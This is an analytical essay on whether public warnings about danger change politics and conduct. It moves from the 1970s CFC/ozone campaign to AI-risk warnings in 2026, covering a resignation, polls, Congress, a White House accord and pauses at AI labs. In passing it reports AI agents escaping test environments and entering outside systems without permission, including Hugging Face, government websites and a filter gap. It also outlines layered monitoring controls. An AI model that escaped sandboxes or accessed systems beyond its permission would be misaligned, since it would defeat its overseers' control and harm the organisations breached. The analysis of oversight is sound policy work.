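The warning about the ozone layer had the clearest political success and the most favourable conditions. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in Nature on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

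A person could wear a hat and stay out of the midday sun, which counts as protective action, though it does nothing for crops or plankton. People could also stop buying aerosols, and in the United States many did. This differs from giving up a faulty car, because someone who gave up hairspray had the same ozone overhead as a neighbour who went on using it. She contributed very slightly to protecting everybody, and the warning helped her only indirectly.

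Still, it was an easy contribution to make, because roll-on deodorants and pump sprays did the same job, often for less money. Aerosol sales fell sharply, some manufacturers changed propellants, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs from nearly all aerosol cans. By then the industry had less to lose from a ban, because its customers had already started to leave.

For the next few years the campaign stalled. Refrigerators, foams and industrial solvents still used CFCs, and consumers could not avoid those uses by buying a different spray can. World production began to rise again. In 1985 countries meeting in Vienna agreed to co-operate on research but did not commit to any cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial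 countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later agreements required a complete phase-out.

The discovery in Antarctica probably sped up the negotiations more than any speech did, though scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were responsible when the countries signed. The manufacturers' attitude also mattered. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported an international limit and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers also had reason to fear that Congress would restrict them but not their European competitors. A treaty would bind both, and its restrictions on trade with non-members gave other countries a reason to join.

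The evidence that warnings helped is better for CFCs than for the test ban. Before 1974 hardly anybody suspected CFCs, so without the scientists' work there would have been no reason to regulate them. This is stronger evidence for the value of the discovery than for the value of telling the public. The fall in aerosol sales is the best sign that the public mattered, since shoppers acted on the news before the federal government banned anything.

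AI lacks several of these advantages. A few companies do build the most powerful models, just as a few made most CFCs, and this should make an agreement easier to negotiate and check. But DuPont could sell its customers another gas that cooled a refrigerator nearly as well, while an AI company has no such substitute for a more powerful model, unless customers would be satisfied with a narrower one. Scientists could also measure the ozone hole, an early stage of the harm, while there was still time to respond, and that might not be true of a sudden loss of control over AI.

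### The warnings nobody remembers

These three cases are famous, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often such warnings work. History books cover a warning that led to a treaty or one that 100 million people watched, but an unanswered letter to a ministry may survive only in someone's private papers.

Suppose that people gave 100 warnings of this kind and five led to political protection. If historians write about four of the successes and ten of the failures, a reader who counts the published cases will conclude that warnings work 29 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 5 per cent. This can happen even if no historian has made a mistake.

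People also have reasons to make a remembered warning sound more effective than it was. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* page, which introduces a new study using the old teeth, says that Kennedy cited the survey's findings when signing the treaty. The claim makes the teeth more interesting, and it may be true, but the passage that PeaceVoice quotes from his speech mentions bones, blood and lungs, not teeth. The several articles that repeat that the survey brought about the treaty may all be relying on one another, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts.

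Some biases run the other way. If a warning works early enough, nothing happens, and people may later remember it as a false alarm. Programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and when few systems failed in January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Such successes are easy to leave out of the count. If people ignored a correct warning of human extinction, nobody would survive to record it. The record can therefore include false alarms about extinction and perhaps averted disasters, but never a complete failure, however likely one may have been.

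A better study would begin with a list of warnings compiled before their results were known. A historian could follow every warning of a national danger that scientists gave a particular legislature over 20 years, including those that turned out to be wrong. That list would still omit warnings that never reached the legislature. It would also mix warnings about avoidable and unavoidable dangers, so there might be very few comparable cases.

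### From three cases to one speaker

For the engineer who resigned and called for licences, the cases establish that a warning about an inescapable danger can help through politics. The ozone treaty is a counterexample to the claim that such warnings are useless in principle, and the test ban probably is too. But she cannot infer from these cases how likely her own warning is to help. Two successes and a doubtful result do not imply a two-in-three chance, and they are equally compatible with a true rate of one in 100.

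Earlier warnings are more useful for checking the separate steps in the engineer's calculation. In the early 1980s most Americans had heard the warning about nuclear war, and most supported a freeze. The Senate nevertheless rejected a freeze resolution in the autumn of 1983. Many of the freeze's supporters doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it, so their support was probably easier to ignore than it looked in the polls. An engineer who sees similar polls about AI should not raise her estimate of the chance that the legislature will act by much, and should first ask what voters think rival countries would do.

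The contributions in these cases were also collective. Her calculation concerned one resignation, while the campaign against fallout involved thousands of scientists and hundreds of thousands of teeth, and no single tooth made a difference to the treaty. Molina and Rowland are the exception, because they knew something others did not, as an engineer with a new test result might.

Time may be the greatest difficulty. More than five years passed between Pauling's petition and the test ban, and 13 between the paper in Nature and the Montreal Protocol. If Hinton is right that only a year or two may be left, a warning about AI would need to reach a government that was already close to acting, as Kennedy's was when the first results from the teeth reached his adviser.

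## What the AI warnings of September 2026 changed in politics

In September 2026 the American government was further from acting on AI than Kennedy had been from a test ban. President Trump opposed slowing the technology down, the midterm elections were eight weeks away, and the safety bill with the best prospects was still a draft.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender 2026) reports that he had worked there for four months and gave up his equity to leave. In a post on X, Coxon accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate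 breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

Journalists and pollsters covered some of the steps between these warnings and a smaller danger almost daily, and others hardly at all.

### How far the warning travelled

Others had given much the same warning before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or joint statements since 2023, most of them by more senior people. The table adds the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Hinton and Bengio signed.

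| Warning | Date | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | May 2023 | No view count |
| One-sentence statement on extinction risk | 2023 | No view count |
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Open letter from AI company employees | July 2026 | More than 1,100 signatures |
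| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 110 million views |

Coxon's resignation post had about 18 times as many views as Leike's and 110 times as many as Sharma's had in its first two days. View counts measure how often X displayed a post, so they include repeat views and views by people who scrolled past it or cannot vote in the United States. They leave out people who only heard about the post on television. Hinton gave his warning to The New York Times, and the 2023 statement spread through news reports. Nobody can say how many people heard either, so Coxon's may not have been the most widely heard warning about AI.

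The warning's reach had little to do with Coxon's rank. The July letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, and its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Lichtenberg found no comparable political response to the letter, though its signatories had far more authority than Coxon and made a specific request.

Hubinger's reply probably mattered a great deal, and according to Axios it made the warning far more explosive. A company can dismiss a departing employee like Coxon as disgruntled or badly informed, especially after four months, but it is much harder to say that about the person who runs the relevant research and still works there. Two more of Anthropic's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

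Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others, who do the same. A trivial event, such as a well-known account sharing a post at the right hour, can start one. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 110 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right.

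They are also poor evidence of what the next resignation post will achieve. Lichtenberg chose the three posts in the table because they were notable, and one reached more than 100 million views. Most people who leave an AI company over safety get no such attention. Anyone planning to resign will probably get a response closer to the one Sharma got, or no response.

### What the polls measured

Pollsters published at least four surveys in the month after the post. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published on 16 September, reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll with broadly the same result. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development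 but not stop it, and were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre, asked about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

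The same opinion about AI risk can put a person in the majority in one survey and the minority in another. A woman who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity would probably call herself concerned. She might describe the risk as moderate or low, depending on the other options the pollster gave her. If her mother has cancer and she hopes AI will find a treatment, she might also think the pace of development is about right.

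The difference between two-thirds in mid-September and 73 per cent at the end of the month therefore does not show that concern rose. Comparing any of these figures with a 2025 poll has the same problem unless the pollster repeated the question.

To credit Coxon and Hubinger with changing people's minds, we would need a poll that asked the same question just before and just after 8 September. Even a clear rise in worry could have another cause, because OpenAI confirmed that month that its AI agents had got into government websites. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi make it plausible that the warnings had some effect, but the polls show only that most Americans were worried by the autumn, and some of them had surely been worried in the summer.

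The answers about priorities are better evidence of what voters might ask for. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, about half of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage, but fewer people gave high importance to competing with China than to keeping AI under human control. The survey did not make people choose between goals, though, so someone who called all of them very important could still back the president when two of them conflict.

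Many voters also worried about other dangers. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI threatening humanity. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A senator could address Theusch's concern with a law on autonomous vehicles without doing anything to reduce the risk of extinction.

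Few people thought either party was better at handling AI, though 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's performance on it. Voters who cared about the issue therefore had no obvious party to reward. That makes worry alone less likely to decide many votes, but it also means both parties can compete for these voters.

### Three weeks in Congress

Lawmakers responded before any of these polls came out. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the House, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Solender counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, who by 11 September had asked for urgent action. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

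Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) connects the American reaction directly to Coxon and Hubinger, and several members of Congress named Anthropic's researchers or repeated their claims. This is the best evidence that the warnings changed anything in politics, but it does not show that the warnings reached Congress through voters. None of these reports counts letters or phone calls to Congress. Members use X too and may have responded to the post itself, or to the public reaction they expected, as Reagan's staff did before *The Day After* aired.

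The engineer in the earlier calculation assumed that voters would have to believe her and then press their representatives, but some representatives may have acted on what they read on their own phones. That helps a speaker because it removes a step at which her warning could fail, but she may not have many determined voters behind her when those representatives lose interest.

The most promising proposal came from Cruz, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that the bill might appear the following week. Gold's sources thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027. But when Coxon resigned, the senators were already working on it, and AI companies and campaign groups were commenting on the draft.

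Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". An engineered pandemic is one way AI might kill enormous numbers of people, so such a law could have reduced part of the danger. It would not obviously have addressed Coxon's main fear, that companies were racing to build something they could not control.

Other members wanted to go further:

- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and the Democratic representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
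- Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative, proposed certifying new models, creating a federal agency, and making companies liable for harm, with criminal penalties.
- Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, promoted an existing bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch", a way for a person to shut an AI system down.
- Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, suggested a select committee on AI with members from both parties.

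The select committee was the most modest of these ideas, and Solender's sources gave it a decent chance. It might have given some members the time and staff to learn the subject, though it would not have restricted anybody. One senior Democrat favoured it because it would save the lawmaker's own staff that work. The same Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

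The Republican leaders who controlled the timetable in both chambers showed much less interest, and those in the House gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had four working days left before the election, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker, planned to use some of that time for an AI bill that dealt only with data centres. Trump said on 10 September that he was not worried about the danger the researchers had described.

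By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterms. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. The bill would have left AI companies in control of the switch. Kennedy thought a broader AI law was impossible before the election and probably also in the lame duck weeks between the election and the new Congress.

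On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. No committee would consider their bill before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties did not yet agree on it.

The same day, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). A single objection doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill. It also doesn't show that Cruz had stopped worrying about AI. He had a competing bill that he still hoped to pass, so he could have fully accepted the warnings and still blocked Warner's bill.

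The warning may have come at the wrong time for legislation. Members of Congress who leave Washington in early October to campaign cannot negotiate a complicated bill, however alarmed they are. An election can also lead them to make promises they would otherwise avoid. Many Democrats told Solender that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. That may have been a real commitment or a way to postpone a difficult subject.

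### The accord of 29 September

While the Senate was failing to agree, Trump held a lunch at the White House for the heads of AI companies. He and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which in this document means AI in general. Trump published the two-page text, including a page of signatures, on his website Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers of control it asks of companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

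1. Controls inside the company monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and attempts by the model to get into computer systems it should not enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them again.
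4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text leaves open turning these measures into law but creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves.

Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that ignores them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that the pact lets the companies decide how much oversight they get. Both are right, and this weakness matters most when the danger is greatest. Suppose an auditor tells a board that a new model has evaded its monitoring, and the company's main rival plans to release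 a similar one next week. The board can delay its own release, but if it doesn't, the public may never learn what the auditor found.

A voluntary promise can still reduce the danger. If the same board delays the model and the engineers repair the monitoring, people are safer even though no legislature has voted. The accord's value therefore depends on whether the companies do anything they would not have done without it, and the signing ceremony could not show that.

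People who signed or supported the accord disagreed about what came next. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). If enough legislators share Sacks's view, the accord could make a binding law less likely.

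The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A task force can recommend rules and give officials a reason to learn about the danger, but announcing one does not restrict any company.

New proposals followed the elections of 3 November. On 4 December, three months after Coxon's post, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described Democrats as turning to that task. The subject had therefore remained on the political agenda after the campaign, which was not certain in September, but the warnings had still not led to a binding federal law against the dangers that Coxon and Hubinger described.

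### Incidents, data centres and earlier lobbying

The accord is weaker evidence for the power of public warnings because AI incidents throughout the year could also explain it. Lichtenberg reports that two OpenAI models apparently escaped from a closed testing environment before the July letter. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. In late September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Görgen adds that the company had not noticed at the time.

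As with the test ban treaty, the accord's terms are some evidence of what influenced it, and they suggest these incidents did. Its first layer specifically covers models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects that language to the companies' disclosures. Basu also presents the accord as Washington's answer to a series of safety failures. An agreement about auditors and unauthorised access looks more like a response to security failures than to a prediction of extinction.

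The warnings may still have affected when it happened. An incident at a testing laboratory can seem like a technical mishap until somebody explains what a more capable system might do in the same situation. Coxon and Hubinger gave that explanation to a very large audience three weeks before the White House lunch. But neither Trump nor the companies credited them at the signing, and Trump had dismissed their fear.

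Opposition to data centres explains the public's mood better than it explains the accord. These buildings, which house the computers that run AI, use a great deal of electricity. Lichtenberg reports that Americans were evenly divided on them until February and March 2026, when three sets of polls found that a majority had turned against them. A later Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 77 per cent worried about higher electricity rates. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new projects.

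Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon spoke to people who already disliked the AI industry, while Hinton in 2023 had no such audience. That would also help explain why Sharma's post, which appeared just as opinion was turning, had so few views. The account is reasonable, but several other things changed between February and September. AI agents broke into more systems, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a senior colleague confirmed what Coxon had written. With only three posts to compare, almost any of these changes could explain the difference in response.

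The House timetable is more convincing evidence. In the week after the warnings, members had four days left, and dozens of them were calling for action on extinction. The only AI bill Johnson scheduled was about data centres, which voters had complained about for months and candidates in important races were arguing about. This suggests that House leaders responded more to sustained local pressure than to a week of alarm.

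That pressure may have slowed AI more directly than anything Congress did. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Most of them were presumably worried about their electricity bills or the view from their houses. Companies can build elsewhere, so the effect on AI development could be small, but talking about extinction may not be the best way to slow the race.

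The third rival cause is lobbying. The Klobuchar bill, the Lieu bill and many of the ideas in Khanna's list came from months or years of work by staff, researchers and campaigners. OpenAI also wanted a national law. On 9 September Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, urged Congress to act before it adjourned, citing the abilities of the company's own models. A company's support for rules makes some kind of law more likely, even if the company is trying to prevent stricter ones.

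Neither the post nor the lobbying would probably have been enough alone. Senators could hurry a draft along two days after Coxon resigned because other people had already written it. Without the alarm, the draft might have stayed out of the news until after the election. It therefore makes little sense to divide the credit between the post and the lobbying.

If Coxon had left quietly, the incidents, the draft bills and the anger about electricity would still have been there in September. Sanders might well have held his briefing for senators, which Gold connects to the security incidents, and the companies would probably have signed something like the accord, perhaps later. But Luna would have had much less reason to demand a special session that week, and Hubinger would probably not have told the public that he put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent. There is good evidence that the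 warnings changed what politicians talked about, weak evidence that they changed what the accord contained, and no evidence that they changed the law.

### Whether attention counts as help

Attention alone does not make anyone safer. If every member of Congress had spent September discussing Coxon's post and then forgotten it, the people he wanted to protect would have been in as much danger as before, and some of them would have been more anxious. Axios described the online reaction as a panic. Someone who thinks useless warnings only cause distress could cite September as an example.

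But the outcome was still open in December, and attention can be useful later. In the engineer's calculation, which uses invented figures, a new licensing law has a 40 per cent chance of working and would then save 80 million lives on average. If the September warnings raised the chance of passing such a law in 2027 by two percentage points, their expected benefit would be 640,000 lives (0.02 × 0.4 × 80 million), even though no vote had yet taken place. If the warnings also helped to bring about the accord, and the accord lowered the chance of the law by three points because it persuaded legislators that they had no need to act, the net effect would be a one-point fall and an expected loss of 320,000 lives, unless the accord's own controls saved at least as many.

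Nobody knows either figure. We can look for effects that outlast the news, since a two-point rise in the chance of a law would have to come from them. A senator who has publicly called the risk frightening will find it slightly harder to call it imaginary next year. A select committee would employ people whose job was to understand AI.

Campaigns can last too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that by the middle of October a movement called Team Human had begun demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. It gives worried people something to join, which the posts alone may not have done. We do not know how many people joined because of Coxon, or how many would have joined a similar campaign anyway.

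The three readings of the efficacy condition lead to different conclusions about Coxon. On the success reading, he had a rescue duty to give his warning only if it prevented a catastrophe, and there is still no sign that it did. On the contribution reading, he could help if a safer outcome still depended partly on more people speaking out. It probably did, because many legislators were undecided in September.

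The likelihood reading concerns what he had reason to expect on the morning of 8 September. He could not have counted on 110 million views, because Leike and Sharma had said similar things to far fewer people. He could have known that senators were working on a bill, that the public was uneasy and that recent incidents had made the danger easier to believe. Those facts made a warning more likely to have an effect, while the election and the president's opposition made it less likely. He could fairly have estimated a modest chance of helping to pass a useful law in 2027, and a modest chance matters because the danger is so large.

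Whether Coxon had a duty to speak also depends on the burden of speaking. He gave up a job and shares in a company that investors were about to value at up to $2 trillion. Hubinger kept his job, at least in the days that followed, and his few sentences may have added more to the warning's effect than Coxon's seniority alone could have. If a rescue duty requires people to speak when they can help without an unreasonable burden, the case for it is at least as strong for a colleague who can confirm a warning as for the person who gives it first.

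## Whether warnings change what researchers and AI companies do

A warning about AI could also make people safer without any vote in Congress. A student who hears it may decide to work on safety, a donor may pay her salary, and a company may delay a model. Researchers, donors and companies have done more than Congress has, but it is hard to tell how much of that the warnings caused.

### More people, and many more papers

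AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and prevent them from doing serious harm. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Field Building Analysis*, a partly machine-written reference page, estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers rose from about 300 to 600, and the number of people doing policy and other non-technical work rose from about 100 to 500. These estimates are rough, but nobody has a much better count.

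Published research has grown faster. The table covers papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences, which an AI model classified from their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

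The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, just after Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, giving researchers powerful systems whose misbehaviour anyone could study. Because the warnings and the new models came within months of each other, we cannot separate their effects by timing.

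The subjects of the papers suggest that the models mattered more. Almost half of the safety papers are about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, or about training models to behave as intended. Companies want that kind of training anyway because it improves their products. Only 34 papers are mainly about models that scheme or deceive, and nine are about keeping control of a model that is trying to escape it. This evidence is only suggestive, because someone who fears extinction might well choose to work on interpretability. Still, if that fear had drawn in most of the authors, more than 43 of the 2,328 papers would probably be on the subjects closest to it.

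Safety papers also increased fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while the number of technical safety researchers only doubled. Much of the increase must therefore have come from people outside the dedicated field. In 2019 five of the nine papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 that could be checked did. Warnings may have helped by making the subject respectable, since a young academic who saw famous names on the 2023 statement could stop worrying that colleagues would think her a crank.

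Progress in AI explains much less about how the field began. Before 2022 few AI systems would have frightened anybody, yet several hundred people already worked on the problem, so arguments must have persuaded them. Some of those arguments were public and some private. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research. He had publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence the summer before, and had just attended the institute's private conference in Puerto Rico. Even Musk would find it hard to say whether the book or the conference led him to give the money.

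Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, had also made AI risk a priority by 2016, so the warnings of 2023 cannot explain its interest. It appears 120 times in the safety papers' acknowledgements, and no other philanthropic funder appears more than ten times, though acknowledgements do not show how much anyone gave.

Training programmes also affect how many people enter the field. Longterm Wiki reports that 37 per cent of their participants go on to safety careers, at a cost of $5,000 to $40,000 for each person who changes career. Suppose a warning leads 100 more students to apply to a programme with 20 places. At that rate, about seven of the 20 who get in will join the field. If the programme would have filled its places anyway, the warning has given it a better choice of applicants but has not increased the number of people joining the field. A speaker who hopes to recruit researchers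 should therefore ask whether anyone has the money to train and employ them.

Surveys of why people entered the field could settle only part of this, because a researcher who read a book at 17, met someone in the field at university and then tried ChatGPT may not know which mattered most.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

The people best placed to change how companies build AI are the companies' own employees. On 28 July 2026, employees of several companies published the statement Pacing the Frontier. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of them withheld their names. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the total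 had passed 1,200 by the next day.

The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. They turned to the government because they thought no company or country could slow down alone.

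Some people suspected the signatories of advertising their products or trying to shut out competitors. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he did so because he agreed with the statement. He adds that everyone he knows who signed is sincere, and there is no good reason to doubt him.

But the letter is weak evidence that warnings had changed the companies. A week before it appeared, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists this among the disclosures that led to calls for government action. It also reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped to shape the letter's wording. So the employees, at least at OpenAI, were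 not forcing a demand on unwilling managers. Executives who want to slow down, but not alone, have good reason to welcome a letter asking the government to slow their rivals too.

Earlier warnings achieved less. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that nobody adopted the pause and that companies went on to build much more powerful models. In February 2026 researchers left Anthropic and OpenAI and publicly expressed concern, which Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described as part of a wider alarm among insiders. Three weeks later Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that competition was weakening safeguards. The Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after a dispute with the company,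 and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

### Two pauses

OpenAI did slow down later in the year, at some cost to itself. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also begun monitoring its models much more closely, which took about a fifth as much computing power as running them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

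OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, but did not mention the July letter. Its first precautions also came before the letter was published, since it began restricting its research systems immediately after the break-in.

The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet, and reached a public chatbot. In IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explains that its safety argument had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed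 and tested the system further.

Coxon had resigned from Anthropic twelve days before this incident. His warning may have made OpenAI more cautious, since the company stopped far more than the run that had gone wrong. But OpenAI had reacted much the same way to the July break-in, well before Coxon said anything. The incident is enough to explain the pause, and there is no sign that OpenAI would have paused then without it.

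Earlier warnings may still have contributed to the pauses. When OpenAI judged that Astra might be dangerous, it used a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which it had first published in December 2023, long before Astra existed. People who worry about a danger in advance can get a company to decide what it will do if certain evidence appears. The evidence then triggers the pause, but without the earlier worry there might have been no threshold. This is probably the most important way warnings have affected companies, and also one of the hardest to measure, because years may pass between the warning and the result.

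Companies can also read similar evidence differently. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments that summer. But *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

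### OpenAI asks for rules

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, but there is little evidence beyond the timing that his resignation prompted the call. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) never mentions Coxon. It cites Astra's abilities, evidence that AI was speeding up research, and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It also endorses four California bills, some of which OpenAI had declined to support, and OpenAI is unlikely to have reviewed all four overnight. Reuters' Rozen linked the new position to concern about AI accelerating its own development, after OpenAI's agents had gone rogue.

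Pachocki's essay was itself a public warning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes its claim that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI named the essay as one of its reasons for changing policy, which is better evidence of influence than anything linking Coxon to the company. But Pachocki helps run OpenAI and could have made the same argument in a meeting, so the essay does not show that the company would have listened to an outsider.

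Outsiders were also applying pressure. On 4 September, legislators responsible for three state AI laws called on the leading companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Five days later, Lehane promised that OpenAI would work with other companies on common standards. The promise may have been a response to the legislators, but OpenAI had its own reasons to want its competitors bound by the same standards.

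It is also unclear how much the new position would change. Alex Bores, a member of the New York legislature, answered the companies' warnings by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit requirements in several states, including Massachusetts. Lehane lists the Massachusetts audits among the measures OpenAI supports. Both could be right if OpenAI had changed its position, but Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that wanted to override state AI laws. A company gives up very little by calling for rules. The two pauses are better evidence of changed conduct because they delayed work OpenAI wanted to do.

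### Who needs to be told

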